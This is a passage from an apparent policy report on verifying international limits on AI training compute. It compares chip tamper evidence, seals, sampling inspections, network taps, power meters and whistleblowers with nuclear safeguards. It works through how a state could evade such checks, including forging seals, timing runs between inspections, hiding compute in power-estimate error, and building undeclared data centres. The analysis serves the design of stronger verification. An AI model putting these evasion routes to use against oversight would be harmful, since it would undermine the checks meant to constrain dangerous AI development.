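The lack of access didn't prove that Iran had diverted anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the Verifier wouldn't need to prove what the Prover was hiding. This would discourage refusal, but a state with a better excuse, such as a war, might still get some sympathy.

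Remote equipment can cover some gaps in inspection. The IAEA reported in August 2025 that cameras, electronic seals and remote data had helped it keep track of nuclear material where inspectors had trouble getting in, particularly in Ukraine. These systems worked more than 99.9% of the time, but that doesn't show they can resist deliberate tampering. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argue in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption don't protect such data well enough against electronic and physical attacks.

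Visits are useful even when the official checks are weak. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) points out that poor security measures can still be an excuse to get inspectors inside, where they can look around and talk to staff. For example, an inspector who came to check seals might notice an unexplained workshop.

### Finding out before the model is finished

Suppose a Prover secretly alters 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million and trains a model past a limit of 10²⁶ operations. If the Verifier examines 300 chips once a year, the Prover can start training just after one inspection and finish before the next. If the Verifier instead examines 25 chips each month and never misses an alteration in the chips it examines, it has about a 91% chance of finding an altered chip before the run ends.

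Using more chips to finish sooner doesn't help the Prover much. With 100,000 altered chips the run would take only a month, but a tenth of the fleet would be altered, and a single sample of 25 would include an altered chip about 93% of the time. But if stripping and imaging a chip takes six weeks, the results will arrive after the model is finished, so on-site seal checks are worth having even if they are less reliable than imaging.

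Late detection can still deter a state that fears the consequences. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and reciprocal violations among the possible responses. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest first requesting clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, stricter checks, temporary shutdowns or partial penalties. Each step takes time, though, which a Prover could use to finish training.

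Tamper evidence offers the least protection against a state that openly leaves the agreement. If the chips only report their use, the state can stop sending reports. At the rate assumed throughout this report, a million chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days, although using that many for one model would be difficult. The other side would have almost no time to react.

If the chips need licenses to run, the state has to disable the license check first. The delay depends on how well the chips resist tampering. If removing the check from 10,000 chips took three months, other states would have three months to respond. A state could also remove the check in secret before announcing its withdrawal, but inspectors who found the altered chips would have an early warning. An agreement that has to survive an open withdrawal therefore needs some tamper resistance as well as tamper evidence.

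### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear inspectors can collect environmental samples and analyse them for signs of undeclared material or activities. Computation leaves no comparable residue. Once a training run ends, the Prover can delete its records and return the chips to permitted work. A meter has to record power use during the run, because nobody can measure it afterwards.

Ansari adds that nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at borders, while AI chips give off no such signal. A state caught diverting uranium may have to give it back, but confiscating chips wouldn't remove a model that the state had already trained and copied.

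Altered chips are also harder to recognise than missing uranium. Removing uranium from a container changes the container's weight or radiation. A chip with one rerouted wire may look the same from outside, run at the same speed and pass every ordinary test, and confirming the change may require destroying the chip. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on evidence that someone had opened a server or moved a chip. That makes seals more important to an AI agreement than to a nuclear one, where inspectors can also measure the material. Yet Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, found that few seals seemed to be designed even for disarmament.

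### Which other checks fail with the chip

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as largely independent, but how independent they are depends on what goes wrong.

| Layer | If the Prover alters the chips | If the Prover can forge seals | If inspectors lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Fails | Tampering is harder to find | Reports may continue, but nobody can check the chips |
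| Network taps | Works, unless the tap needs honest chips to decrypt the data | Fails | The Prover can disconnect the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors | Works, if the Verifier knows the chips' true performance | Fails | The Prover can disconnect the sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Works | Works | Loses regular contact with staff |
| Interviews | Works | Works | Stops |
| National intelligence | Works | Works | Works |

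The taps and sensors would sit in the Prover's buildings, probably in sealed cases. If one forgery technique worked on all the cases, the Prover could falsify everything inside them. Using several kinds of seal and enclosure from different makers would reduce this risk of common-cause failure.

**Network taps** could record only samples of the traffic, because storing everything from even a server-level tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The Verifier would then have to match the samples to the declared work, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

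**Power sensors** can't reveal what a chip is calculating, but they can show that it is working when it is reported as idle. If the Verifier's estimates could be wrong by 5%, a Prover with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The sensors also wouldn't detect a forbidden workload disguised as a permitted one that used the same power. To check the declared work, Baker and colleagues propose having trusted computers repeat random parts of it. If those computers used the Prover's model of chip, a trojan in that model could affect both the work and the check.

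Cameras and registries either supplement the six layers or form part of them. They could help a great deal against physical attacks, because a Prover usually has to take a chip out of its server and into a laboratory to work on it. A camera could record the removal, and a registry would show if the chip wasn't returned. Neither depends on the chip's output being genuine, as long as inspectors don't identify chips by their signatures. But a registry that started today would have gaps, because smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

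A Prover can also avoid the taps, meters and cameras by building a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Finding hidden sites would depend on registries, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers.

**Whistleblowers** can report any of these violations, and tampering creates more potential witnesses. If each participant had an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation in a year, an operation with 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 technicians would have an 18% chance. A class break therefore makes tampering cheaper and, because it needs fewer people, easier to keep secret. Changing a chip's masks at the factory might involve more people, since someone with manufacturing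 experience told Baker and colleagues that such changes normally need several approvals.

Real participants wouldn't be independent, because a state would choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and the Verifier, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They also warn that AI could reduce the number of people who know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 in 2023, but AI now does much more of the work at leading developers. A state would find it harder to do without technicians who open servers and move chips, so whistleblowers may remain more useful for exposing physical tampering than forbidden training.
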